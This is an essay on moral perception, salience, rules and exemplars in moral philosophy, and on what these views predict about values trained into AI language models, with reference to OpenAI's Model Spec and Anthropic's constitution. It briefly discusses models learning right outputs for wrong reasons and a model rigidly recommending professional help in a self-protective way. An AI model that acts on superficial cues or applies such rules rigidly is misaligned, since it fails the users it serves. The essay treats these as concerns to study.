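# Moral perception and moral salience: what the research predicts about values trained into AI models

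## Moral perception, rules and exemplars: the terms and the question

Moral perception means noticing a morally relevant feature of a situation without first reasoning one's way to it. Philosophers have long disputed how much of good moral judgement consists in this, and psychologists have more recently joined the dispute. On one view, a good person is above all someone who notices what matters. Others emphasise applying the right rules, and many psychologists think that quick responses come first and slower reasoning sometimes corrects them. The dispute now matters in practice because companies train values into language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude), and each view implies something about how a learner will behave in a situation its teachers did not foresee.

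A dinner host believes that nobody should press alcohol on a person who is trying to give it up, and he would say so at once if asked. One guest has twice put her hand over her glass and asked for water. The host, halfway through a story, sees an empty glass and fills it with wine. When she doesn't drink it, he teases her in front of the other guests. He has the right rule and would apply it correctly if he thought of it, but it never occurs to him that it applies here.

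The host had to do three things. He had to notice the hand over the glass and recognise it as a refusal. He had to judge what the refusal called for, which was certainly to stop pouring, but perhaps also to change the subject so that nobody asked her why. Then he had to act. A different host might notice the refusal but judge badly and, meaning well, ask her across the table whether something is wrong. Another might notice and know what to do, but go on teasing because everyone is laughing. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) divide moral competence in much the same way in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. An agent recognises the relevant features of a new situation, links them to reasons, draws a conclusion from those reasons, and lets the conclusion constrain what it does. They argue that if recognition fails, skill at the other steps is irrelevant.

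### The terms

People notice only some features of a situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) describes a student in occupied Paris who asked Jean-Paul Sartre whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. The student gave his mother and the Free French an importance he did not give to eating French cheese or wearing a uniform. Moral salience is how strongly a morally relevant feature stands out to someone among everything else in a situation. It depends on the surroundings. In a quiet kitchen, the hand over the glass would probably have stood out to the host.

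Moral sensitivity, the term researchers use when they test language models, is the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. Somebody can have this ability and still miss a case. The host missed the problem at the dinner, but he would see it immediately if a friend described the evening to him in four sentences the next morning. Kilov and colleagues sometimes use the term more broadly, to include acting on the basis of those features. The two are worth keeping separate because a model might list every relevant feature when asked, yet ignore them all when it acts.

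The word "perception" suggests a stronger claim than some people want to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* discusses the thesis that seeing or hearing something can justify a moral belief directly, without inference, much as seeing a cat justifies the belief that there is a cat. Critics reply that wrongness doesn't look like anything, or that it cannot cause anything and so cannot cause an experience. The dinner example holds whichever side is right, because the host missed an ordinary fact, that a guest was declining a drink, and that fact mattered morally.

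Hutton's objection in the same debate targets a theory about people, but it also bears on language models. Hutton points out that someone reading a book about the brutalities of slavery can form a justified belief that slavery is wrong while seeing only words on a page. A model that works from text is always in that reader's position. If moral perception strictly requires senses, such a model has no moral perception, but we can still ask whether it registers the relevant features without working them out first.

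A rule is a general statement of what to do or avoid in all cases of some kind. Much of everyday morality relies on looser principles, such as that one should normally help people in dire need, where "normally" allows exceptions that nobody has listed. Generalism is the view that moral judgement depends on a supply of general principles, and particularism is the view that it does not.

An exemplar is a particular case that a learner has encountered and stored, and compares with new cases. (A prototype is a typical case that summarises many exemplars.) A host who once embarrassed a cousin in just this way has an exemplar, and he may recognise the next such evening faster than the host who only has the rule. But any two cases resemble each other in some respect. A surrogate motherhood contract can be compared to an agreement with a babysitter, which is clearly acceptable, or to an agreement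 with a prostitute, which is less clearly acceptable. Which comparison is better depends on whether childcare or payment for the intimate use of a body is the more relevant feature, and the stored cases do not settle that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Shelly Kagan concluded that theorists who argue from cases must rely on some theory of how such features interact. If so, a learner taught purely by cases may still end up with something like rules.

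An automatic process is a mental process that is fast, unintentional and hard to stop. Deliberation is slow, effortful reasoning about what to do. The distinction between them is separate from the one between noticing and following rules. The host could have worked out by deliberation that a guest who keeps asking for water does not want wine, and people follow plenty of rules automatically, as most drivers do at a red light.

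### How a language model acquires its conduct

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developers adjust in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a huge collection of writing. The collection includes advice columns, court judgments, novels and many quarrels, so the model learns a lot about how people talk about right and wrong. After pretraining, the model can continue a text but does not yet behave reliably as an assistant.

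Midtraining is further training on documents after pretraining. The model still learns by prediction, but the developer selects the documents or has them written for the purpose, and they may describe how the model itself ought to behave. The developer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations, which are training examples that show the desired behaviour, typically a request together with a good answer. This makes the model more likely to produce answers of that kind. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers vary this procedure and sometimes repeat or mix the stages.

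A case is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the cases the learner trained on. Suppose a developer wants a model that does better than the host, and trains it on a few thousand conversations in which a user writes that she has given up drinking and then asks for dinner ideas. The model learns to leave out the wine. Later the same model works as a shopping agent, and a user asks it to repeat last year's party order, which included six bottles of wine. Her calendar, which the agent can read, has shown a weekly recovery meeting since March, but nobody has mentioned drinking. The same concern applies, and a good assistant would probably check before ordering, but the model now has to notice the meeting among hundreds of irrelevant facts.

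The model may have learned what its developer meant to teach, or it may have learned to react to the phrase "given up drinking". Its training scores would look the same either way. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI lists this problem among the reasons its models do not fully behave as it intends. It says a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then do something unintended when the situation changes. It adds that no training process can cover every context in real use.

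### What "trained with rules" can mean

A report that a developer trained a model with rules may refer to any of three procedures. An example of such a rule is "do not encourage a person who has given up drinking to drink".

The developer can put the rule into documents and train the model to predict them. The model then gets good at producing text that states and discusses the rule. This doesn't establish whether the model will act on the rule, since the host could have recited his rule too.

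The developer can instead give the rule to the grader during reinforcement learning. The grader consults the rule for every answer, but the model receives only a score and may never see the rule. For the model, this is closer to learning from cases, however many rules the grader uses.

The developer can instead place the rule in the prompt, the text that the model receives before it answers. This doesn't change the model's numbers, so strictly speaking it isn't training, although developers also train models to follow their prompts. With the rule in the prompt, the model doesn't have to recall it, but still has to connect it with a weekly entry in a calendar.

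Demonstrations also vary in whether they give a reason for the answer. One may show only a menu without wine, while another may show the same menu and explain why it has no wine. A learner could draw many lessons from the menu alone, such as to avoid wine, to avoid alcohol in recipes, or to keep menus short. A stated reason rules out some of these, at least for a learner that connects the reason with the answer. Researchers have begun to test whether models make this connection.

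### Rules and judgement at OpenAI and Anthropic

A specification is a document that states how a model should behave. OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, is built around a chain of command that ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. A fairly small set of hard rules applies to everyone, so no user can persuade the model to help build a bomb. Below these rules is a larger set of defaults, which are best guesses about what people want when nobody has stated a preference. For example, a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to roast him.

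For grey areas, OpenAI adds considerations to weigh and short worked examples. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, while the violating answer starts by raising ethical questions about the business. In terms of the dinner, this example teaches the step after noticing. Tobacco's harm is hard to miss, and OpenAI wants the model to judge that it does not call for a lecture.

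OpenAI writes detailed rules because it thinks intelligence does not tell a model which trade-offs to make among values on which people disagree. In mathematics, it says, intelligence can often replace such rules because success has an objective test. Published rules also let outsiders tell whether a behaviour is a mistake or a policy. OpenAI concedes that explicit rules will not capture everything, and it expects trust to depend increasingly on broader dispositions, such as avoiding bad surprises, as systems become more autonomous.

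On October 29, 2026, OpenAI moved some way in that direction. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explained that models need to understand human intentions and values to exercise good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

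It is debatable how much this changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them philosophically similar. He argues that the five values are still rules of action, and that the contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has if anything widened, because OpenAI cut back what had been whole sections on loving humanity and being curious. The passages he quotes mostly support his view. OpenAI warns against both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that privately decides what a user "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that she may regret it, but the decision remains hers.

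Anthropic's earlier constitution for Claude was a list of standalone principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist (Fortune, 2026). In the new version, published in January 2026, Anthropic set out to explain its reasons to the model, because it believes a model has to understand why its developers want something in order to cope with novel situations. In *Claude’s Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) grant that rules are predictable, make violations easy to identify, make manipulation harder, and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. But they add that rules do not cover every situation, and can do harm when someone applies them rigidly where they do not serve their purpose.

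Anthropic generally favours judgement over rules. It reserves rules for cases where errors would be very harmful, where judgement may not be robust enough, or where the lack of a firm commitment would encourage manipulation, and it sets out a few things that Claude should never do. Elsewhere it hopes that Claude will understand its situation well enough to work out the rules itself. Anthropic writes its constitution primarily for Claude, whereas OpenAI writes the Model Spec primarily for people. According to The Decoder, Anthropic also uses the constitution to create synthetic training data, which is artificially generated text that models learn from.

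Anthropic's case includes a prediction about models. Suppose Claude learns the rule "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" and follows it even when this does the person no good. Askell and colleagues worry that Claude will come to see itself as caring more about self-protection than about the person it is talking to, and that this self-image will carry over to unrelated situations. They offer this as their present understanding, and experiments can test it. The specifications are evidence only of what the companies want, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave accordingly.

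Another part of the case is that Claude is highly capable, like the experienced senior professionals we let use their judgement instead of a checklist. This analogy holds only if training has done for the model what years of practice did for the professional. Any argument from human psychology to language models depends on a similar condition.

Some of the conditions are easy to meet. If people extend a lesson to new cases according to how closely those cases resemble the old ones, then any learner that generalises by similarity should show the same pattern, with or without feelings or a body, provided that it treats roughly the same features as important. A finding that people judge differently in a hurry is harder to carry over, because something in the model has to correspond to being in a hurry, and it is not obvious that answering without written-out reasoning does. Findings about noticing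 depend on the material the learner is given. The host had a whole noisy room in front of him, while researchers often give a model a tidy paragraph by someone who has already chosen what to mention, which Kilov and colleagues regard as the most favourable condition a model could have. Pretraining also has no close human counterpart. A situation that is missing from the demonstrations may have appeared thousands of times in the pretraining text, so it may not be new to the model. For each finding about people, the question is whether it should hold for a model trained in one of these ways, and what would have to be alike in the person and the model for it to do so.

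## The view that moral competence is mainly seeing what matters

The dinner host had a good rule but didn't think of it when it applied. Several philosophers believe that a great deal of moral failure is like this. They think their colleagues have spent too much time on how people should choose between options and too little on how people come to see those options. On their view, someone could know every sound moral principle, reason from them flawlessly, and still treat people badly.

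### Choosing within the world one can see

The philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch developed this view against a picture of morality that was common among British philosophers in the 1950s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch* describes a picture in which everyone inhabits the same world of facts, and values come only from people. In this picture, morality concerns how a person acts and on what principles, and what goes on in her mind beforehand matters only if it leads to a choice or an act.

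*The Idea of Perfection* (The Yale Review, 1964) contains Murdoch's counterexample to the view that morality consists only of choices and the acts that follow from them. A mother, M, thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but undignified, rude and childish. M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D and never shows her opinion. Then she begins to suspect that she is snobbish and jealous, and decides to look again. Gradually she comes to see D as spontaneous rather than undignified, and as youthful rather than childish. Murdoch lets us suppose that D has emigrated or died, so D's behaviour cannot have changed, and M's behaviour was faultless all along. Yet M has surely been doing something good in the meantime, and the view that only choices and acts matter leaves nothing in it to praise.

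Murdoch calls what M does attention, a word she takes from the French philosopher Simone Weil. She uses it to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". Attention takes effort because people easily form false pictures of one another that suit them. It matters for action because, as Murdoch puts it, "I can only choose within the world I can see". Suppose D asks to come and stay. If M sees D as pushy, she has to decide how to put her off politely, but if M sees D as lonely, she is already wondering which room to give her. Murdoch concludes that most of the choosing is over by the time people make an explicit choice.

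Murdoch admits that M might be fooling herself because she is reluctant to think of her son as unhappy, and that in real life it could be very hard to tell. Murdoch therefore stipulates that M's new view is the just one. Anyone who wants to teach or test moral perception can't do that, since a kinder description of somebody is not always a truer one. M also reasons about her own motives and concludes that her view of D is suspect before she looks again, so even for Murdoch, deliberation can improve what a person sees.

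Lawrence Blum, whom Murdoch influenced, has a plainer example, which Jennifer Lyn Wright retells in the *Review Journal of Political Philosophy* (Wisnewski, 2007). John and Joan sit side by side on a fairly full subway train. A woman stands near them, struggling with the weight of two full bags of groceries. John is aware of the woman but doesn't notice her distress. Joan does notice it, and for Blum her perception "already provides her with a reason for action".

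John's belief that people should give up their seats to those who are struggling doesn't help the woman if he doesn't notice that she is struggling, even if he applies it impartially and can defend it better than Joan could. Blum writes in *Moral perception and particularity* (1994) that unless people perceive a moral situation accurately, their principles and skill at deliberation "may be for naught". He thinks that whether people see or miss the morally relevant features of a situation is one of the most important moral differences between them.

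John sees the woman, and he could probably say afterwards that she had some shopping with her, but he doesn't notice that she is uncomfortable. So noticing comes in degrees, and John would pass a test that asked only whether anyone had been standing nearby.

Even if the principle about seats listed signs of distress, such as a person shifting her weight or repeatedly changing her grip, John would still have to notice them. Every rule leaves a gap between its general wording and the particular situation, and a further rule for closing that gap leaves another. Blum calls the process that bridges the gap "moral judgement".

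A defender of rules can accept nearly all of this. The example is invented, so it shows that principles can fail in this way but not how often they do. It also doesn't explain why the woman's distress stands out to Joan. Perhaps Joan has learned that other people's discomfort matters, which is a general claim.

### Why a list of rules runs out

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, tries to explain what a person like Joan knows and why nobody could write it down. His example is kindness. We can rely on a kind person to act kindly when a situation calls for it. She acts because the situation calls for kindness, not from blind instinct like a lioness defending her cubs, so she must be aware that the situation calls for it. Kindness therefore involves a reliable sensitivity to what situations require, which McDowell calls "a sort of perceptual capacity".

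This sensitivity has to include more than concern for people's feelings. Sometimes an action will upset one person, but what matters is that someone else has a right to it. A genuinely kind person can tell when this is the case, so she also needs the sensitivity that makes people fair. McDowell concludes that the virtues are all one complex sensitivity rather than separate abilities, and that words like "kind" and "fair" describe different things people do with it.

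Many philosophers would say that the kind person's knowledge must consist of principles, and that she deduces her judgements from them. For example, nobody should offer wine to a person who is giving up drinking, this guest is giving up drinking, and so nobody should offer this guest wine. Perception would supply only the ordinary fact that the guest is giving up drinking.

McDowell replies that this works only if somebody could state the principles, and he finds it quite implausible that anyone could. However subtle the code, whoever wrote it would meet cases where applying it mechanically seemed wrong. The person who wrote the rule about wine may meet a guest who is cutting down rather than stopping, allows herself one glass on Saturdays, and would hate to see the host skip her in front of everyone. The writer can add an exception for her, but will need another one for somebody else. McDowell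 insists that the writer need not have changed his mind when this happens, since his formula was never the same thing as his view. He had never thought that the host should humiliate such a guest.

McDowell uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of following a rule to answer the objection that, without a formula, people who judge case by case are making it up as they go along. A rational person treats like cases alike, and the objection assumes that only a principle can settle which cases are alike.

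A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004 and 1008, sincerely believing that he is continuing in the same way. Any run of correct answers is finite and fits more than one way of continuing. The pupil's answers up to 1000 therefore don't show whether he has what we would like to attribute to someone who understands "add 2", a mental mechanism that will always produce the right numbers. A pupil with that mechanism would have written the same numbers up to 1000, and this pupil, if asked, would have said that he was adding 2 each time.

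McDowell thinks we are right to be confident that ordinary pupils told to "add 2" will write 1002 after 1000. This confidence rests on the fact that people with a common nature and a shared way of life find the same things similar, and so find the same next step obvious. Nobody has inspected a mechanism in the pupils' minds that guarantees the answer. The words "add 2" guide us only because we already agree in this way. If that is good enough for arithmetic, McDowell argues, it can be good enough for ethics. A person who has run out of arguments and can only say "But don't you see?" may still be making a correct judgement that is consistent with her earlier ones.

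This argument applies to all rules, including "add 2", and nobody thinks that "add 2" is a useless instruction or that arithmetic can't be written down. So the argument removes one reason for thinking that morality must be codifiable, but it cannot establish that morality is uncodifiable. McDowell's positive case rests on the claim that moral rules have endless exceptions, and he mostly relies on the reader to find that plausible. It is plausible, but a person who believes in a single principle, such as maximising happiness, will not see it as a strong objection.

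In McDowell's account of teaching, a teacher tells or shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks a little about why, and the pupil then copes with new instances unaided. This is remarkable, and it remains so if we suppose that the pupil has extracted a hidden formula, because we must then explain how he guessed the formula from so little. McDowell prefers to say that such teaching changes and enriches the pupil's sense of which situations are alike, against a background of common human nature and shared forms of life. A language model has read an enormous amount by people who share that background, but it has not lived as they do. McDowell wasn't thinking about machines, and it is hard to say whether reading about the background is enough.

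### How general knowledge shapes what stands out

Often several things matter at once. McDowell describes somebody who misses a pleasant party to comfort a friend in trouble. She cares about her friends, and presumably she also likes parties. Which concern moves her depends on whether she sees her friend's trouble or the fun she would have as the salient fact.

An obvious objection is that the friend's trouble stands out to her because she already knows that friends in trouble matter more than parties, so her sensitivity is just the application of a general rule. McDowell agrees that what stands out to her depends on what she already understands. In his account, a person's whole conception of how to live interacts with all the facts that might matter and brings one of them to the foreground. That fact combines with a particular concern, such as concern for her friends, and she acts. But he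 denies that anyone could write out her conception of how to live as a ranking of concerns, fixed before she meets the cases. People who try will produce approximate generalisations, and examples followed by "and so on", which help only a listener who has already begun to catch on.

This answer seems right as far as it goes, but it gives a good deal away.

If general knowledge shapes what a person notices, teaching her general truths may help her notice more. Barbara Herman develops this idea in defense of rules, using what she calls "rules of moral salience." The remaining dispute is whether sentences alone can pass the knowledge on.

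McDowell also makes the stronger claim that, for a virtuous person, the friend's trouble silences the attraction of the party rather than outweighing it, so that the party is no longer any reason to go. In his view, someone who notices the trouble and goes anyway has not fully seen it, because desire has clouded his view. The theory is hard to refute because every failure to act counts as a failure to see. The more modest claim, that people often fail because they don't notice, is easier to test.

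### Features that count for and against

Particularists go further than McDowell's point about exceptions. W. D. Ross (1930) had already allowed that no exceptionless principle settles what a person should do overall, but he thought that certain features, such as showing gratitude, always count in an action's favour, even when something else matters more. Jonathan Dancy denies even this. He defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example that a remark's being funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

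Suppose a learner scores remarks by adding 2 points if they are funny and subtracting 4 if the occasion is a funeral. It will make fewer remarks at funerals but will still prefer funny ones there, because being funny adds 2 points everywhere. To get this right, it needs another term, say minus 5, that applies only when a remark is both funny and at a funeral. Being funny then adds 2 points at a party and subtracts 3 at a funeral. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,013 combinations of two or more that might need a term like this, and real situations have far more than ten features.

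A generalist can reasonably reply that the extra term is just one more principle, about joking at funerals. Holism counts against short principles with fixed weights but is compatible with longer principles that mention the context. To get from holism to particularism, Dancy has to show that moral thought doesn't need the longer principles either.

Holism also makes it unclear why cruelty deserves more attention than the colour of somebody's shoes, since any feature could be a reason in the right context. Some particularists answer that certain features are default reasons, which count unless something in the context prevents them from counting. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most versions of this answer are either implausible or too weak to help. Still, a learner seems to need defaults of some kind, because without them it would have to work out what matters from scratch in every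 case.

Critics also say that we need principles to rely on one another. Dancy replies, in a passage quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Ethics without Principles*, that we already rely on people to act sensibly without first giving them principles of rationality, and can rely on them to act rightly in the same way. This is a fair reply for people whose upbringing was roughly like ours, but it is less reassuring for a learner that may not find the same cases similar.

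### What a learner might have instead of rules

None of this explains how a brain could hold moral knowledge without rules. Paul Churchland, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, proposed an answer based on artificial neural networks, which are simplified models of brain cells and their connections. His example in *Rules* is a small network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces.

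The network has 4,096 input cells, which register the brightness of different parts of the picture. Each input cell connects to all 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 connections. Every connection has a weight, a number that strengthens or weakens the signal passing through it. The middle cells connect in turn to five output cells, each representing a different emotion.

At any moment the middle layer has 80 levels of activity. We can treat these as the coordinates of a face in an 80-dimensional space, just as two numbers fix a point on a map. Before training, the positions mean nothing. The trainer shows the network a face, compares its output with the correct answer, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many repetitions with many faces, the happy ones lie close together and far from the sad ones. The centre of the happy region is the prototype, which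 need not match any face used in training. The network classifies a new face by the region in which it falls, without having been given a rule about upturned mouths.

Churchland suggests that people acquire moral categories in the same way. Experience gradually divides their space of possible situations into those that matter morally and those that don't, then separates bad actions from praiseworthy ones, and then distinguishes lying, cheating, betraying and so on. To see that someone is cheating is to have a pattern of brain activity close enough to the prototype for cheating. He offers this map as a conjecture, but it explains why people jump to moral conclusions from scraps of evidence, since the brain matches an incomplete pattern to the nearest prototype. A situation is ambiguous when it lies near two prototypes that call for different actions. In an argument about abortion, one side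 describes a clutch of cells and the other a miniature person, each trying to move the listener towards a different prototype.

Churchland's arguments against rules are less convincing than the model. He points out that many social animals know what behaviour is acceptable, although they have no language to state a rule in. This shows only that some social knowledge doesn't need rules. He also argues that a brain has no time to search its whole stock of rules for the relevant ones. That counts against a slow search through a list, but a network might retrieve the relevant rule as fast as it recognises a face. His comparison with skills is better. He says nobody can write out rules that would turn a reader into a pianist or a chess master, although chess masters do study many books. Andy Clark has replied that Churchland undervalues what language adds to moral thought.

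Matthew J. Brown, a former doctoral student of Churchland's, argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (Blog of the APA) that the account still fits today's language models. They are far more capable than the networks Churchland studied, but they too consist of layers of cells with weighted connections, and Brown thinks most of the technical changes make little philosophical difference. But it seems important that a language model can follow a rule placed in its prompt, whereas the face network cannot read. Churchland's prototypes may still be a good account of how the model recognises that the rule applies.

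Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an engineer, described five stages through which a learner might pass from rules to perception. Driving illustrates them. A novice follows rules about things anyone can recognise, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses signs she has learned from experience, like the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver has too many signs and rules to deal with, so she chooses a plan and attends to what matters for it. A proficient driver sees immediately that she is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide what to do. An expert lifts her foot off the accelerator without having to decide. The brothers thought that ethical skill develops similarly. A child starts with a rule such as "never lie", and a mature adult mostly responds to the situation without consulting rules.

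The novice's rules are more useful than this story suggests, because people can follow them without noticing much. If the dinner host had followed the rule "ask before you pour", he would have done no harm, even though he missed every sign his guest gave. His actual rule, by contrast, helps only someone who can tell when it applies.

Another difficulty is that moral experience may teach people less than driving does, unless somebody tells them what they failed to see. A driver who takes a bend too fast finds out at once, and Churchland's network receives the correct answer after every face, but John gets off the train without learning that he missed something.

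### Two predictions about learners

If this view is right, a learner that has rules but no practice in noticing will fail mainly by not recognizing when the rules apply. Blum says roughly this about people, and extending it to language models is an inference from his account. Such a model should state its rules correctly and apply them well to a short description that names the relevant feature, but do worse when the feature is one detail among hundreds. The shopping agent would order the six bottles of wine and then, if the user mentioned her recovery meetings, agree that it should have asked first. The prediction would be wrong if such models usually mentioned the relevant feature and then misjudged what to do about it. It also shouldn't hold for rules like "ask before you pour", which need almost no noticing. Pretraining complicates any test because it may already have given the model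 plenty of practice in noticing.

The other prediction is that a wide variety of cases will prepare a learner better than a longer list of rules. Churchland himself makes part of this prediction, warning that a narrow or skewed set of examples produces categories that don't match the social world. Brown likewise says that a network's accuracy depends on how representative its training data are. The comparison with rules is an inference, mostly from McDowell and Dancy. Each new rule has its own exceptions, and the learner still has to recognize when it applies.

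The variety of training cases matters more than the number. A thousand more conversations in which users announce that they have given up drinking would teach a model very little. It would learn more from subtler signs, such as a hand over a glass, a calendar entry or a sudden change in someone's usual order. It would also need cases in which the same sign means something else, such as a guest who covers her glass because she is driving home. If McDowell is right about how pupils learn, the cases should also include some discussion of why the action was right.

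Even a learner trained on excellent cases will eventually meet a situation that resembles none of them. On Churchland's account, it will tend to treat the situation as an instance of the nearest prototype it has. It would then typically err by seeing something that isn't there, whereas the learner with only rules would notice nothing.

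## The view that moral competence rests on rules

Blum doesn't explain why the woman's distress on the subway stood out to Joan and not to John. Perhaps somebody taught Joan as a child to look out for people who are struggling. If so, she noticed the woman because of something general she had learned. Someone who thinks moral competence rests on rules can therefore agree that John failed to notice, and add that people learn to notice by learning rules.

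### Rules about what deserves attention

The philosopher Barbara Herman developed this idea in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985) to repair Immanuel Kant's ethics. Kant asks an agent to take his maxim, roughly his own account of what he is doing and why, and check whether he could will that everyone act on it. But a single action fits many maxims. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, retells Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who poisons a group of Nazis through their water supply. He can truthfully say that he is moving his arm, operating a pump, replenishing the water or poisoning the people in the house. "I am moving my arm" passes Kant's test, while "I am fatally poisoning the inhabitants of this house" fails it. The man cannot learn from the test which description to use, so he must already know that the poison matters and the movement of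 his arm doesn't.

Herman thinks agents use what she calls rules of moral salience to pick out the features of a situation that need moral attention. Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, gives their form as "x is morally salient", where x might be lying, stealing, helping someone or keeping a promise. Herman says these rules are "not themselves moral rules", and agents still have to apply Kant's test to find out whether they may act. People acquire the rules through upbringing, so the rules vary with culture and education.

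The dinner host's own rule concerned what to do about a guest who is giving up drinking. He also needed a rule of moral salience, perhaps that it matters when a guest turns down what you offer her. A six-year-old can learn that long before she has heard of alcoholism, and it might have drawn the host's attention to the hand over the glass. Herman thus accepts most of Murdoch and Blum's view. She agrees that noticing comes first, and that a person who fails to notice will reason from the wrong description of the situation, however well he reasons. But she holds that what he notices depends on general knowledge that other people have taught him.

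Tsu, a particularist, doubts that any set of rules could pick out every morally relevant feature. He argues that any feature can matter in the right context, and no finite list includes them all. Yellow shoelaces, for example, matter if you have promised your girlfriend to wear them on a date. Herman can answer that her rule about promises covers the shoelaces, since anyone who takes promises seriously will attend to what he promised. Tsu replies that a man could take promises seriously and still forget the shoelaces after a long day's work. That is true, but people who notice things without rules can forget them too. Herman can accept Tsu's point as long as people without her rules would notice even less.

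Tsu also objects that the rules have exceptions. Causing pain isn't particularly salient when a nurse draws blood for a cholesterol test, and neither is lying in a game of bluff. Herman admits this, because rules complicated enough to exclude every exception could not guide anyone's attention. Tsu concludes that Herman's rules might lead to "moral hallucination", which seems overstated. Exceptions do little harm when a rule only makes someone look more closely, and far more when it dictates what to do. If the patient winces, the nurse checks that he is all right and carries on.

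A bigger worry is that people can grow up with bad rules. In *Moral Literacy*, Herman (1997) accepts that people reach adulthood with inherited faults and with values that may not be adequate to what they will face. She therefore treats moral competence as a kind of literacy, which includes the ability to gain more moral knowledge. She compares it to musical literacy, which a person lacks if Mozart and Verdi sound the same to her, even if she has memorised many facts about opera.

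Herman's later work is about people who meet moral facts that are new to them. In a review of Herman's book *Moral Literacy*, Martin mentions feminist analyses of pornography, whose arguments taught people to look for harms that had been there all along. Martin says Herman never directly explains why somebody committed to old principles should be good at improvising, and suggests that practice in extending those principles to new circumstances might help. If so, people need cases as well as rules, even on Herman's view.

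### Predicting, teaching and trusting

People rarely think of principles when they act. *Moral theory and its role in everyday moral thought and action* (Hooker, 2018) describes a case in which you are beside an old woman who is about to step backwards into a pothole. You think of warning her, and perhaps of picking her up, but you never consider pushing her in. Hooker grants that no principle goes through your mind, but argues that you must have been sensitive to the difference between harming and helping her, and that somebody could write that sensitivity down as a principle.

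The fact that a sensitivity can be written down as a rule does little by itself to support generalism. Somebody could also write down the sensitivity of a dog that growls at men in hats, but nobody thinks the dog has a principle. People, however, can use the written version. When a child asks why you warned the woman, you will probably answer with a principle. Hooker thinks principles also help when a quick response fails. If you are unsure whether it would be unkind to tell your brother that his new grey beard makes him look ten years older, you might ask whether it can ever be unkind to do what is best for someone, for his own sake. If you find an answer, it will apply to other people as well as your brother.

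Rules can be worth having even among people with excellent judgement. Suppose a thoughtful, generous friend borrows money and promises to repay it in June, but will do so only if she sees no better use for it in the meantime. She may well be right about the better use, but you cannot count on having the money back by then. Hill (2007), in *The Importance of Moral Rules and Principles*, takes a similar lesson from David Hume, that a rule cannot serve its purpose if people may break it whenever they judge that breaking it would do more good. Firm, shared rules let people coordinate and give each person some assurance that the others will comply.

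Dancy replies that we already trust people to be sensible without giving them principles of rationality, but this doesn't quite answer the point. Your friend is sensible, but you don't know what she will do in June, as you would if she followed a firm rule. Hill's argument supports shared rules about promises, violence and similar matters, but it doesn't follow that all moral judgement consists in applying rules. Hill doesn't think so either, and he agrees that nobody can codify morality for every conceivable circumstance.

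Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge make a more ambitious argument. As Tsu reports it, practically wise people reliably notice what matters, even though their minds are limited like everyone else's. They could not do this if the features that might matter were too many to manage, so the number must be manageable, and rules can list them. McKeever and Ridge accept Dancy's point that a feature's significance can change with the context, and they write the exceptions into the rules. For example, the fact that an act keeps a promise counts in its favour unless the promise was coerced.

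Tsu finds further exceptions. For example, a promise not to harm an innocent person should count even if it was coerced, and a promise to kill a friend's enemy shouldn't count. A shorter rule would be that a promise counts unless its content is immoral, but that doesn't help a learner who doesn't yet know what is immoral. The argument also assumes too quickly that a person can state the features she can manage. Most people can recognise hundreds of faces, but hardly any of them could write down how they do it.

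### What words add to experience

Churchland held that the rules people can state capture little of what a moral person knows. Clark (2000), in *Word and Action*, largely accepts Churchland's view that brains learn prototypes from cases, and agrees that no set of maxims could capture all of that knowledge. But he thinks Churchland has misunderstood what maxims are for. They are tools that help people act morally, as a plough helps people farm, rather than summaries of what people know.

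His most interesting argument is that learners that work from examples tend to find superficial regularities and miss deeper ones unless somebody re-describes the examples for them. For example, two poker hands, one running from nine to king and the other from ten to ace, become obviously alike once a player calls each a "straight".

Clark also cites an experiment in which researchers trained chimpanzees to associate one plastic token with matching pairs, such as two shoes, and another with mismatched pairs, such as a shoe and a cup. These chimpanzees could then judge that two cups and two shoes show the same relation, although cups look nothing like shoes. Chimpanzees without the token training could not learn to do this. Clark guesses that the trained animals recalled the tokens and simply compared those.

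Moral words may work in the same way. A forged receipt does not look much like a house seller's careful silence about damp, but a learner who has the word "deception" can group the two and start to look for other cases. The Dreyfus brothers saw maxims as tools that novices later outgrow. Clark thinks moral talk makes some of the expert's experience possible, because without it she would not have seen the pattern in her cases. The chimpanzee result supports this view only by analogy, since sameness is a much simpler relation than deception.

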